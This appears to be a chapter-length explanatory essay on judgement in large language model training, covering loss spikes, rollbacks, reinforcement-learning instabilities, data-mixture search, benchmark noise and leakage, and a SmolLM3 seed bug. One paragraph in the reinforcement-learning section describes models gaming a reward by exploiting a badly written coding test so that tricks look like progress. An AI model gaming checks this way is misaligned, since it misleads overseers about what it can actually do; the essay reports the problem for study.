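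On this run, the gradient norm provided any warning of a spike only in the last ten steps before it, and the team suspected that the rise was already part of the spike. Once a spike has happened, its height and duration help the engineer judge how serious it is. One spike lasted a single step, peaked at a loss of 1.07 and did no harm. Another took the loss to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps, and the loss had still not fully recovered when the team went back about 2,500 steps. Half the spikes in the first phase of the final run lasted four steps or fewer, so waiting a few steps before intervening wastes little training. But a run that continues for long in a damaged state saves damaged checkpoints.

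Lowering the learning rate may prevent further spikes, but it slows learning. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the same team, reports that the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, in a run whose learning rate gradually fell. On K2-Horizon, the team kept the rate at its peak, and spikes continued until late in the run. The team suspects the constant rate caused this. The smallest model in the new family used a falling rate and had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training. This supports the team's explanation, but the model also differed in size and data.

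Even a team's own smaller runs can be a poor guide to how stable a larger run will be. K2-Horizon's models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters trained on the same batches at every step, yet the smaller one needed 43 rollbacks and the larger one 13.

### Three different trillion-parameter runs

Microsoft AI trained a model with about a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens in the main stage of pre-training. The loss spiked several times early on but recovered quickly each time, without the engineers skipping any batches or manually changing the training configuration. They found from their logs that the spikes mainly affected code and coincided with too many tokens going to a few experts.

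The engineers had dealt with one source of crowding before training began. In a new model, the parameters that produce queries and keys are random and small, so attention gives nearly equal weight to every earlier token. Each token receives roughly an average of the text before it, and because these averages are similar, the router sends many tokens to the same experts. In Microsoft AI's illustration, the busiest expert received almost four times an equal share of tokens and at least one received none. The engineers fixed this by multiplying the output of each attention layer by factors that start at zero, so the model at first processes each token separately. Attention comes in gradually as training changes the factors. With this fix, the busiest expert received about 1.6 times an equal share and the least busy about half of one.

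The company also used query-key normalisation and gradient clipping, and it calculated the attention scores, router scores and output logits in 32-bit precision. We can't tell from its run which precautions mattered most. It had also trained a 600-billion-parameter predecessor on the same number of tokens, so its engineers had recent practice. They chose to leave the early spikes alone, when a nervous team might have rewound to an earlier checkpoint.

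*DeepSeek-V4* reports that going back to a checkpoint restored the run for a while but did not stop the spikes from returning. The engineers then clamped certain values inside the experts, keeping one component between −10 and 10 and limiting another to at most 10. They also made the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, while the rest of the model used the current ones. This breaks the loop in which a change to the model immediately changes the routing, which in turn changes the model. Routing with the older copy adds about 20% to the time per step, so software switches it on after a spike, together with a short rollback, and switches it off later. DeepSeek says it has no full theoretical explanation of why either measure works.

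Kimi K2's smooth curve is a third case at similar scale. Together, the three cases show that a lab could not have predicted how its own training would go from another lab's published recipe for a trillion-parameter run. They don't show which lab was most skilled, because the three used different designs, data and optimisers.

### Reinforcement learning fails in other ways

In pre-training, the text stays the same whatever the model does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data, so a small defect can spoil the data and the spoiled data can make the defect worse. In the version that Microsoft AI used, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes an answer with score R more or less likely according to its advantage A:

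A = (R − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Generating answers and training on them usually involve different software, because the first needs speed and the second needs gradients. The model may also have changed since it wrote an answer. To correct for this, the training software calculates an importance ratio for each token:

r = probability in the model being trained / probability when the answer was written

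r × A then determines how strongly the token changes the model. If the model has not changed, r should be exactly 1. But two programs with the same parameters can round differently and compute different probabilities for the token.

| Probability in the generating software | Probability in the training software | Ratio (should be 1) | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 2% too strong |
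| 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 20% too strong |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 4 | Four times too strong |

The distortion is worst for unlikely tokens, where a tiny absolute error makes the ratio r large. The standard method caps r in some cases, but not when a token in a bad answer appears to have become more likely. If the generating software gave such a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.06, the token affects the update 60 times as strongly as it should. Microsoft AI found that these uncapped ratios sometimes caused catastrophic jumps in the gradient. The company now ignores tokens with ratios above 50.

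The company traced other failures to less obvious mismatches. When the model writes an answer, its software samples only from the most likely tokens, which together make up 97% of the probability. If the training software includes the excluded tokens in its own calculation, the run can collapse within a few steps. The engineers now record which tokens were excluded during sampling and exclude them again in training. They also noticed that the two programs disagreed more when the model mixed foreign words into its English reasoning, so they gave it a small reward for staying in one language.

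Loss of variety is a separate danger. If the model writes nearly the same answer every time, every score is the same and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from those answers. Engineers track variety with entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens the model writes. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33, while a choice between 99% and 1% has only 0.06. The upper limit on r affects entropy because it controls how fast an unlikely token can become more likely. Microsoft AI found that too high a limit made the output increasingly random and too low a limit made it repetitive. It replaced manual tuning with a rule that raises the limit when entropy is below a manually chosen target of 0.3 and lowers it when entropy is above, keeping the limit between 2.5 and 5.

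Gaming of the score is harder to spot because it looks like progress. Suppose 16 of 128 answers to a coding problem pass by exploiting a badly written test, while the rest are honest attempts that fail. The formula gives each passing answer an advantage of about +2.6 and each failing one about −0.4, so training strongly favours the trick. Microsoft AI's filter would keep this problem, because its pass rate of 12.5% falls within the filter's range of 10% to 80%. Only reading the answers, or running a checker built for that trick, would reveal it.

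Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint is less useful in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Microsoft AI found that some instabilities had entered the model's parameters many steps before its performance collapsed, so an earlier checkpoint often had the same fault. The engineers went back to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, trained it on about a million successful answers from later versions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Answers selected from several strong checkpoints worked better than answers from the final checkpoint alone. The engineers needed to restart training this way less often as the software improved.

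In a large experiment, Microsoft AI started with a model that had not been trained on worked examples of reasoning and trained three specialists from it, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. The science and mathematics run was the longest. The engineers raised the maximum answer length in stages from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000, then combined the specialists and finished with a short final run. The resulting model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. These scores suggest that the recipe as a whole works, but they don't measure how much each safeguard contributed.

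*DeepSeek-V4* also trained specialists separately with a version of the same algorithm. DeepSeek then replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage used for its previous model with one in which a single model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for them. For tasks without a simple right answer, DeepSeek used the model itself as the judge and trained its judging by reinforcement learning too. That reduces the need for human labels, but when the score rises, engineers have reason to doubt the model's judgments as well as its answers.

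### How far judgement becomes a default

There is good evidence that each generation of models turns judgement into default settings, though it is less clear that new methods create new things to judge. The proven designs that Hugging Face recommends as starting points have already had many instabilities debugged. Google invented z-loss to deal with a problem in one run, and many labs now include it from the start. People used to decide on every rewind, but software now makes most of those decisions at DeepSeek and on K2-Horizon.

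Defaults work best in the setting that produced them, and QK-Clip shows how quickly that setting can change. Moonshot needed QK-Clip, which limits attention scores, because its new optimiser, Muon, made training more efficient per token but caused those scores to explode more often than Adam did. Others then had to decide whether Moonshot's threshold of 100 suited their models. *DriveZero* (2026), on a self-driving system, used 1,000. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of up to 4,800 in a healthy 7-billion-parameter model, where about 27 heads had large scores by design. It set a separate limit for each head because a threshold of 100 would have interfered with all 27.

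QK-Clip has also shown limits in small-scale tests. It became unstable at high learning rates in *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), and *Musec* (2026) reported oscillations and some outright failures. Less than a year after the Kimi K2 report, *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) made query-key normalisation work with the attention design that had previously prevented its use. In a 400-million-parameter test, this produced lower attention scores and fewer large spikes than QK-Clip. A lab that stopped work in mid-2025 would have recorded QK-Clip as the solution and missed this alternative.

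Expert routing follows a similar pattern. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and Kimi (2026) said in its announcement that routing and optimisation become "first-order challenges" when so few are used. The company introduced a balancing method that removes one sensitive setting, and changed Muon to treat each attention head separately. The title of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) suggests that Muon may have created another routing problem.

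Defaults seem to be replacing judgement on individual problems, but it is unproven that they are reducing the total judgement a frontier run requires. If they were reducing it steadily, large runs should need fewer interventions over time. Google handled about 20 spikes on PaLM in 2022, while K2-Horizon needed 40 deep rollbacks in 2026 and Microsoft AI reported no manual changes to its configuration. These counts measure different things, but they don't show a steady decline.

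A lab that only wanted to recover its old capability could avoid many of the new problems by reusing its old design. Its main difficulty might be newer chips, which tend to gain speed from shorter number formats. Chen and colleagues found that lower precision can make a previously stable recipe fail late in training. The old settings file would record the learning rate and the clipping threshold, but not how close the run had been to becoming unstable.

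## Choosing the data mixture

An old settings file would also record the proportions of the data mixture, which are hard to work out and can stop being right when the model grows or the sources change. Microsoft AI had hundreds of sources to choose from and a budget of 30 trillion tokens for its trillion-parameter model.

With a fixed budget, more of one source means less of the others, and a source's value depends on what else is in the mixture. Two collections of programming exercises may contain much the same problems, so the second adds little to the first. A source can also help with a different subject. In Microsoft AI's trials, more text from PDFs and more web pages about mathematics made models better at predicting graduate physics problems, while more code did not. The best text is scarce. A team can train on it repeatedly, but the model learns less each time and eventually memorises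 the text instead of learning from it.

### What counts as a better mixture

Suppose source j makes up a share p_j of the training text. The team wants the shares that give the lowest value of

F(p) = w₁L₁(p) + w₂L₂(p) + … + wₙLₙ(p)

Each L is the loss of a model trained on mixture p, measured on one kind of text that the team has kept out of training. Each w is the importance the team gives to that kind of text. The shares must add up to 1, and each must satisfy

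p_j ≤ k × N_j / R

where N_j is the number of tokens in the source, R is the number of tokens in the whole run, and k is the most times the team will let the model see any source. If a source has 0.3 trillion tokens, the run has 30 trillion and k is 8, the source can make up at most 8% of the mixture.

People have to choose how much weight each skill gets before a computer can search for the best share of each kind of data. Microsoft AI wanted a model that was good at code and reasoning, so it gives coding a weight of 0.5, mathematics 0.175, other science and engineering 0.175, general knowledge 0.1 and languages other than English 0.05. Changing the weights can change which mixture is best. If lower scores are better, and mixture A scores 0.95 on coding and 1.00 on everything else while mixture B scores 1.00 on coding and 0.96 on everything else, then A has the better weighted average when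 coding has a weight of 0.5 (0.975 against 0.980). With a weight of 0.3, B is better (0.972 against 0.985). A lab that resumed work after two years and wanted a different kind of model would therefore need a different mixture, even if its data and model design had not changed.

### Predicting from small models

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, points out that no team can afford a full training run for every candidate mixture. Teams usually train many small models on different mixtures and fit a formula that predicts the loss from each data source's share of the mixture. They then use the formula to find a promising mixture and test it in a larger model.

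In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models, each with about a million parameters, on random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection of text. This took about 2% of the computation needed to train a single model with a billion parameters. They then fitted a predictor made of many decision trees, which could estimate the loss for a million new mixtures in under ten seconds of processor time. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss to get their final choice.

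To test the predictor, they trained 64 models with a billion parameters each on other mixtures. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. A model trained on the chosen mixture averaged 47.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for the proportions the Pile's creators picked by hand. DoReMi, an earlier automatic method that adjusts the shares while it trains a small model, reached 46.8 and needed about ten times as much computation. But a model trained only on general web pages also scored 46.8, so simply using web pages would have captured most of the gain over the hand-picked mixture.

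The Allen Institute for AI developed a later version of the method while building its open Olmo 3 models. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested choices that earlier papers had made without much explanation. They found that the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of sources, and recommend at least 3(m + 1) trials for m sources, or 75 for 24 sources. For each test task i, they fit the formula

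L_i(p) = c_i + exp(a_i · p)

where c_i and the list of numbers a_i come from the trial results. The mixture with the lowest predicted loss did not turn out best in practice, because the search also exploits errors in the predictions. The team got better models by adding a penalty for moving far from the natural proportions, in which each source's share matches its size.

They also tested how small the trial models could be. Mixture rankings from models with 30 million parameters had a correlation of about 0.90 with those from billion-parameter models, but the correlation fell to 0.73 for models with one million. This seemed to contradict *RegMix*, which gave its trial models' size as one million parameters, until they inspected its public code and found that it built models closer to 15 million. Liu and colleagues had stated that their count left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens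 into numbers, which may account for the difference. A team that copied the one-million figure without noticing this exclusion could have built trial models too small to rank mixtures reliably.

Hugging Face tried DoReMi and another automatic method in past projects. Both drifted towards the data's natural proportions, and neither beat careful manual trials. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face therefore ran its main data trials at the full size of 3 billion parameters, on 50 or 100 billion tokens each. Earlier research had recommended a mixture with 25% code, on the grounds that code also improves general reasoning. When the team tried this, scores on English benchmarks fell significantly. The team settled on 10%, which did not improve those scores but taught the model to program.

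Others have found that small trials are less reliable for some subjects than for others. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that tiny models are inaccurate guides for mathematics and code, and that many labs run mid-sized trials instead. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that as models grew, the best mixture had a larger share of knowledge-rich text and smaller shares of mathematics and code. *FastMix* (2026) claims to cut the search for a mixture from hundreds of GPU-hours to nearly one, but a faster search helps only if the mixtures that work best for small models also work well for large ones.

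### How often a model can see the same text

Developers disagree on how many times training data can be repeated. *Olmix* cites earlier work which found that up to four passes through the same data do almost no harm, and Chen, Murray and colleagues used four as their limit. Hugging Face had 54 billion tokens of mathematics for a first training stage of 8 to 9 trillion tokens. It held mathematics to 3% of the mixture because a larger share would have meant more than about five passes. Microsoft AI allowed up to eight passes.

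The right limit probably depends on the model. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier studies that concluded that larger models overfit repeated text more easily. It recommends testing different numbers of passes on a smaller model trained on the same number of tokens per parameter as the full-size model.

Repetition also distorts small trials, because a short run may not use up a source that the full run will repeat many times. Suppose a source has 10 billion tokens and makes up 10% of the mixture. A full run of 1 trillion tokens goes through it ten times, but a trial of 10 billion tokens uses only a tenth of it, which makes the source look better than it will be in the full run. A team can correct for this by cutting the source to 100 million tokens for the trial, so that the trial also makes ten passes over it.

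*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) tested this correction with Wikipedia text and a model of 1.17 billion parameters. With trials one-sixteenth as long as the full run, the corrected method came within 0.10 of the best share, while the uncorrected method was off by 0.85. But the correction failed with models of 30 million parameters, the size *Olmix* used, because the reduced source contained too little text for such a small model to learn from.

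Microsoft AI shrinks sources in a similar way when it tests them at several model sizes. During mid-training, it also looks for signs of memorisation. If much of the model's recent improvement on a source comes from tokens it already predicts with near-certainty, the company limits further repeats of that source.

### The ranking that reversed

*RegMix* relies on rank invariance, Liu and colleagues' term for the assumption that if one mixture beats another in small models, it will also do so in large ones. Microsoft AI found a case where this assumption failed.

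While developing an earlier generation of models, the company wanted to know how much the pre-training mixture affected later reinforcement learning in coding and STEM. It produced two mixtures, using different search methods and different weights for its tests. One was about half code, and the other had much more STEM text and was meant to do best on STEM. In models with 5 billion active parameters (those a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token), the STEM-heavy mixture had the lower loss on STEM text kept out of training.

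The company then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, changing only the proportions of the sources. The STEM-heavy model had the lower loss on the STEM test early on, but the code-heavy model overtook it around the middle of training and finished ahead.

When the engineers looked at the losses on individual sources, they suspected two that contained high-quality STEM text but had more near-duplicates and less variety than the rest. These two made up 11.8% of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one. Microsoft AI hypothesizes that these sources helped small models a great deal but had too little variety to keep helping a larger one. The two mixtures also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't prove the hypothesis.

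Such sources could mislead a team, as an example with invented sizes shows. Suppose the two sources together held 500 billion tokens, but only 100 billion remained once near-copies were removed. At 11.8% of the mixture, they would supply 59 billion tokens of a 500-billion-token trial, so each distinct passage would appear 0.6 times on average. In a run of 20 trillion tokens, they would supply 2.36 trillion, and each distinct passage would appear about 24 times. Yet a count based on the full 500 billion tokens would show fewer than five passes through the data, which is below Microsoft AI's later limit of eight. A limit on repetition therefore protects a team only if the team has already removed the near-duplicates.

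The reversal is a problem for small trials in general because researchers have mostly checked them against models far below frontier size. *RegMix* and *Olmix* measured rank agreement in models of up to a billion parameters, and so did *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which compared 23 ways of preparing data. Even when the correlation across dozens of mixtures is high, the trials can misrank the best two or three, which are the ones a team has to choose between.

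Discovering this also took a lot of computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens. By that measure, the two 23-billion-parameter runs together used almost 90% as much as the main pre-training stage of Microsoft AI's final model. Few organisations can afford such a comparison, and one that had trained only a single large model on the STEM-heavy mixture would not have known that the alternative was better.

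Afterwards, Microsoft AI paid more attention to how each mixture's results changed across the scaling ladder, in addition to its score at one size. It divided its data into about ten categories and trained several thousand small models, with 760 million to 4 billion active parameters. It alternated between two kinds of search. In one, it adjusted the proportions of sources within a category, such as code files and proposed code changes, with everything else fixed. In the other, it adjusted the proportions of the categories and left the mix within each unchanged. Finally, it trained a few leading candidates with 2.8 times the computation of the category-balancing trials and picked the best.

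This time, the best candidate stayed the same at the larger size. That is encouraging, but the larger size was only 2.8 times the smaller one, and the final model has almost nine times as many active parameters as the largest small model. The company did not train a second full-size model on another mixture, so nobody knows whether the ranking held at full size.

### The mixture Microsoft AI used

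The search ended with these proportions for the main stage of pre-training.

| Kind of source | Share of mixture | Tokens used (trillions) | Distinct tokens available (trillions) | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 16.4 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| STEM | 15.8% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| General web text | 14.9% | 4.5 | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| Other PDFs | 4.7% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
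| Books and journals | 3.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| Other multilingual text | 1.6% | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.06 |

The last column is the number of tokens used divided by the number available. The rounded figures give 1.6/0.3, or about 5.3, for mathematics and 4.5/8.1, or about 0.55, for general web text. Microsoft AI had 29.2 trillion distinct tokens for a run of 30 trillion, so it could have trained the model with almost no repetition. It chose instead to train on the mathematics about five times and leave out almost half of the general web text, or 3.6 trillion tokens.

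Natural proportions would have given about 25% code and 28% other multilingual text. The search doubled the share of code and cut the share of other multilingual text more than 17-fold. Both changes fit the weights the company had chosen, 0.5 for coding and 0.05 for multilingual text.

For mid-training, the company moved further in the same direction. It raised STEM and mathematics to a combined 35%, kept code at 55% and left 10% for everything else. It used stricter filters and changed the proportions but added no new sources.

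### What reports leave out

Even this table gives only averages for large groups. Each group contains several data sets, and the model was trained on some of them more times than others. Microsoft AI withholds the full list of data sets and suppliers for privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons, and it doesn't name the two STEM sources it came to distrust. A competitor could therefore copy the 15.8% share for STEM and still fill it with the kind of repetitive text that caused the trouble.

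Other detailed reports also break the data down only as far as categories. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large open model, lists 19 categories and explains that the mixture favoured variety for about 15 trillion tokens, then quality. It says the mixture was adapted from those of two earlier NVIDIA models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* gives the planned percentages by language and category for each stage, but the first stage ended after 6.4 trillion of about 8 trillion planned tokens.

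Smaller open projects publish more about their mixtures. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the size of every source and the number of training passes over it, including sources that the team considered and rejected. *OPEN-1B* (2026) publishes the whole mixture for a small model, but that mixture keeps the sources in their natural proportions, with 0.89 passes through each. It is easy to publish and copy because nobody had to search for it.

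### Repairing a recipe after its sources change

If our idle lab kept its data and wanted to train the same model again, it could reuse the old mixture unchanged, so archived data sets are valuable in a rebuild. But if a licence has expired or a new web crawl has replaced the old one, the lab has to decide which of the old numbers still apply.

The Olmo developers faced a version of this problem whenever they added, removed or revised a source. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that they could treat the unchanged sources as a single block and keep the old proportions within it. Suppose three old sources have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the team adds a fourth. The team then only has to run trials to find the best split between the old block and the new source. If that split is 40% old and 60% new, the new mixture is 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

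One test of reusing old proportions covered five rounds of changes, which took the number of sources and topics from 24 to 64. Searching from scratch each time took 832 trials and improved results by 12.2% over natural proportions. Reusing the old proportions took 216 trials and improved results by 11.6%. Together, those 216 trials took about a fifth of the computation needed to train one of the billion-parameter models used to test the result. Reusing the results of old trials instead of the old proportions took 268 trials and gave an 11.4% improvement. So a lab that had kept its final proportions but lost its experimental records might not be much worse off.

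The shortcut works less well when new sources affect the same abilities as old ones. When the team added a large collection of code, it also reconsidered the share of web pages about software, which raised the improvement to 12.0%, with 272 trials in all. Somebody had to notice that the code and the web pages were related, but a team that missed this would have lost only 0.4 percentage points.

These results come from billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The models in Microsoft AI's failed prediction were trained on 200 times as much text. Small trials could therefore help engineers fix a mixture without revealing that a source stops helping late in a frontier run. An engineer who remembered the two repetitive STEM sources would know to check for near-duplicates first. The final list of proportions would not include that warning, but one sentence in the lab's notes would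 preserve it.

The lab would also need its data-cleaning software and its private test texts. When the same passage appears in two of Microsoft AI's data sets, the software keeps it only in the one ranked higher on a fixed list. Changing one data set can therefore remove text from another, so a source's 5% share of the mixture may be drawn from different text even though nobody has edited that source.

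An outside team with only the published table would lack the individual sources, the proportions within each group and the texts that Microsoft AI used to compare mixtures. It could use the table as a starting guess, but would have to assemble its own data and repeat most of the search.

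## Judging which results to believe

Someone has to decide whether to believe the result of each ablation. Leaked test questions, badly worded prompts and chance can all distort it. Even a real improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one.

### How a score rises without a better model

Two runs with the same settings finish with different scores if they start from different random numbers or read their data in a different order. The score also depends on when the team measures it. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 training checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. A candidate that beats the baseline by one point on this test may therefore be no better. They also trained 20 models that differed only in their starting numbers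 or data order. Tests that varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints of one model, so a team can estimate the noise without repeating the run.

Short tests also add noise. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error is 3.9 points on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval and 1.6 points on 1,000 questions, the number Hugging Face used from most tests in its ablations. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels out some of this error.

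A noisy test can still be useful if good and bad models score far apart on it. Heineman and colleagues therefore divide the spread of scores across models by the variation among scores from one model's late checkpoints. If models score from 30% to 40% and the checkpoint scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the ratio is about 20. Tests with higher ratios were better at predicting which of two data sets would produce the better large model. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios gave better predictions than the whole exam.

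More careful measurement does not help when test questions have leaked into the training data. Questions commonly leak through GitHub, the main public store of code, because researchers post copies of tests there, often with solutions. Microsoft AI found that data meant to improve coding also improved scores on obscure general knowledge. The company attributes such results to leaked tests, but an engineer who took them at face value might conclude that models learn general facts from code.

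Removing leaked test questions from training data is difficult. Microsoft AI excludes Hugging Face's website, which hosts many test sets, and deletes text that closely matches a test question, but it calls these methods imperfect. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) points out that filters designed for ordinary text work poorly on code. *ReMaRL* (2026) gives an example from KodCode, a set of programming problems that several projects use for training. One KodCode problem asks for the same function as a HumanEval question, with the same name and the same example sentence, "Mary had a little lamb". It passes one project's filter, which keeps any problem with at least three tests, because it has six. Quality filters can even make leakage worse, because they favor clear questions with worked answers. *Gaperon* (2025) found much of MMLU's electrical engineering section on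 an educational website, and it reports that some quality filters raise the proportion of leaked questions in the training data.

Leakage is worse for some tests than others. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples from four large text collections for questions from 12 tests, and for nine of them it found matches for fewer than 0.3% of the questions. But each sample contained at most a million documents, so the full collections could contain many more matches.

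Formatting can change a score even when nothing has leaked. Microsoft AI found that in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the shared part of the prompt uses Unix line endings, which are one invisible character, while the exercises use Windows line endings, which are two. How a model reacts to the mismatch depends on which line endings it saw in training, so a new source of training code could raise or lower its MBPP score without changing how well it programs. MATH, a set of competition problems, requires the model to put its final answer inside a particular typesetting command, so a correct answer without the command can count as wrong. The company saw such effects in many experiments and says they can mislead even experienced researchers.

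### The scaling ladder and efficiency gain

Microsoft AI found that the benefits of new designs and data sets often shrink as training gets larger, so it tests a change at several sizes before adopting it. Its scaling ladder runs from a model with 12 layers and 365 million active parameters to one with 78 layers and 35.6 billion. The number of layers determines nearly everything else. The width, for instance, is always 256/3 times the number of layers, which gives 1,024 for the smallest model and 6,656 for the largest. This keeps the models the same shape, so a difference between sizes is less likely to come from an accidental change in proportions. Within an experiment, every model is trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter. When a change passes, it becomes part of the baseline for the next experiment.

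To compare a candidate with the baseline, the company first fits a curve to the baseline's results:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the loss and C is the cost of training, usually the number of arithmetic operations. E is the loss that no amount of training would remove, A sets the size of the rest, and α sets how quickly it falls as C grows. Suppose the candidate reaches loss L′ at cost C′. The cost at which the baseline would reach the same loss is

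C_baseline = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/α)

and the efficiency gain is C_baseline / C′.

Suppose a baseline has A = 0.5, α = 0.1 and E = 0.8, with compute measured in units of 10²⁰ operations. At 100 units, the baseline's loss is 0.5 × 100^(−0.1) + 0.8, or about 1.115. A candidate using the same compute reaches 1.107. The baseline would need (0.5/0.307)^10, or about 131 units, to match it, so the efficiency gain is 1.31. The 0.008 improvement in loss, which looks trivial on a graph, is equivalent to giving the baseline 31% more compute.

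Suppose the team repeats the test with 10,000 units of compute. The baseline reaches a loss of about 0.999 and the candidate 0.998. The baseline would need about 10,500 units to catch up, so the gain has fallen to 1.05. A team that had tested only the smaller size would have expected far too large a gain. The larger result is also fragile, because the gain would vanish if the candidate's true loss were 0.999. Someone has to know how far to trust the third decimal place before using the change in a run that costs millions of dollars.

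Comparisons between designs also depend on whether efficiency is measured by operations or by running time. Microsoft AI normally counts operations, because years of software tuning have made established designs faster and running time would make new ones look unfairly slow. It compared its own layout, which alternates expert layers with ordinary ones, with a common design that has experts in every layer. One version of the common design was slightly better when measured by operations, with an efficiency gain of 1.03, but clearly worse when measured by time on the company's machines, at 0.82. The company therefore kept its own layout, though a team that expected to make the common design faster could reasonably have chosen that one.

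Developers don't always choose the option with the highest gain. Compared with 256 experts per layer, 512 gave a gain of about 1.19 and 1,024 gave about 1.35. The company chose 512 to balance the model's quality against the cost of training and running it.

Even with the ladder, the team has to extrapolate to a larger model and to much longer training. Most of the company's trials of model designs use 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, while the final model was trained on about 865 in its main stage. This extrapolation can go wrong, as with the data mixture whose ranking reversed halfway through a large run.

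### Loss against accuracy

Microsoft AI calculates efficiency gain from a model's loss on text that it has kept out of training. It has nearly 40 such tests, including private code, graduate-level problems with worked solutions and trivia questions that it commissioned. Each test measures how much probability the model gives to each correct next token in the text, so the model doesn't have to answer anything.

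Loss on the correct answer shows progress that accuracy misses. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer to a problem a probability of 0.1%, and a change in the data raises that to 2%. The model will almost certainly still answer wrongly, so its accuracy remains zero, but its loss on the answer, −ln p, falls from 6.9 to 3.9. Measuring loss also takes little compute, since the model does not have to write out long answers. At each step the model sees the correct text so far, so early mistakes don't carry forward, and odd formatting affects the result less. Building a test is easier too, because any relevant text is enough to start with, while a good set of questions takes experts several rounds of work.

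Heineman and colleagues tested this preference independently. Using models that an earlier project had trained on 25 different data sets, they checked how often the better of two models with 150 million parameters predicted the better of two with a billion. Guessing would be right half the time. They compared the models once by ordinary scores and once by bits per byte, a form of loss measured on the correct answers.

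| Test | Correct predictions using ordinary scores | Correct predictions using bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| ARC Easy (easier science questions) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| PIQA (practical physical knowledge) | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Bits per byte led to better predictions in 90% of cases across all 30 tests. The improvement was largest where small models could hardly answer any questions. Hugging Face had dropped SocialIQA from its ablations as too noisy, and these results suggest that it could have kept the questions and changed the scoring. But bits per byte made forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's result much less accurate on SQuAD and Jeopardy, two tests of factual answers. The main comparison also ranks small and large models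 on the same measure, so it shows that loss rankings tend to last as models grow, not that the model with the lower loss will answer more questions correctly.

Bits per byte also lets researchers compare losses between models that divide text differently. Suppose one model splits a 12-byte phrase into three tokens and needs 4 bits to predict each, while another splits it into four tokens and needs 3 bits for each. The second has the lower loss per token, but both need 12 bits for the phrase, or 1 bit per byte. Microsoft AI uses this measure to compare its model with other companies' models.

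Loss can mislead in other ways. Hugging Face points out that a model trained on Wikipedia has a lower training loss than one trained on web pages, because Wikipedia is easier to predict, but the model isn't necessarily more capable. Testing both models on the same held-out text avoids that mistake, but an average can still hide a decline in one skill. Loss before reinforcement learning also may not show how well the model will learn from it. Microsoft AI reduced its learning rate to a tenth of the peak during pre-training, instead of the more usual hundredth, because this gave better results after reinforcement learning. The company says that finding the measures that best predict later performance is an unsolved problem.

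Some faults show up only when people use the model. Test scores for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 did not reveal that the company's data-processing software had deleted every system message, the standing instructions that tell an assistant how to behave. Staff discovered the fault by chatting with unfinished versions of the model.

### The SmolLM3 seed bug

An observation of this kind led Hugging Face to restart SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens. The run had gone smoothly for two days, with the loss falling and scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning rising. But the team also compared the model with saved checkpoints from its predecessor, SmolLM2, at the same points in training. SmolLM3 was doing worse, even though it had 3 billion parameters to SmolLM2's 1.7 billion and what the team believed was a better data mixture.

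The engineers had already tested the changes to the design and the data, so they suspected the training software. The most obvious remaining difference was tensor parallelism, which splits the model's large tables of parameters between GPUs. SmolLM3 was split across two GPUs, while SmolLM2 fitted on one. To test this, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's design, data and settings, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The split version had a higher loss and lower test scores throughout.

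They then compared the parameters of the two versions and examined the code. A model starts training with random parameters, which software generates from a number called a seed. Both GPUs were using the same seed, so they produced the same sequence of random numbers, and the two parts of each split table started out correlated instead of independent. The model could still learn, but less efficiently. The engineers fixed the bug with a couple of lines of code that added each GPU's position in the group to its seed.

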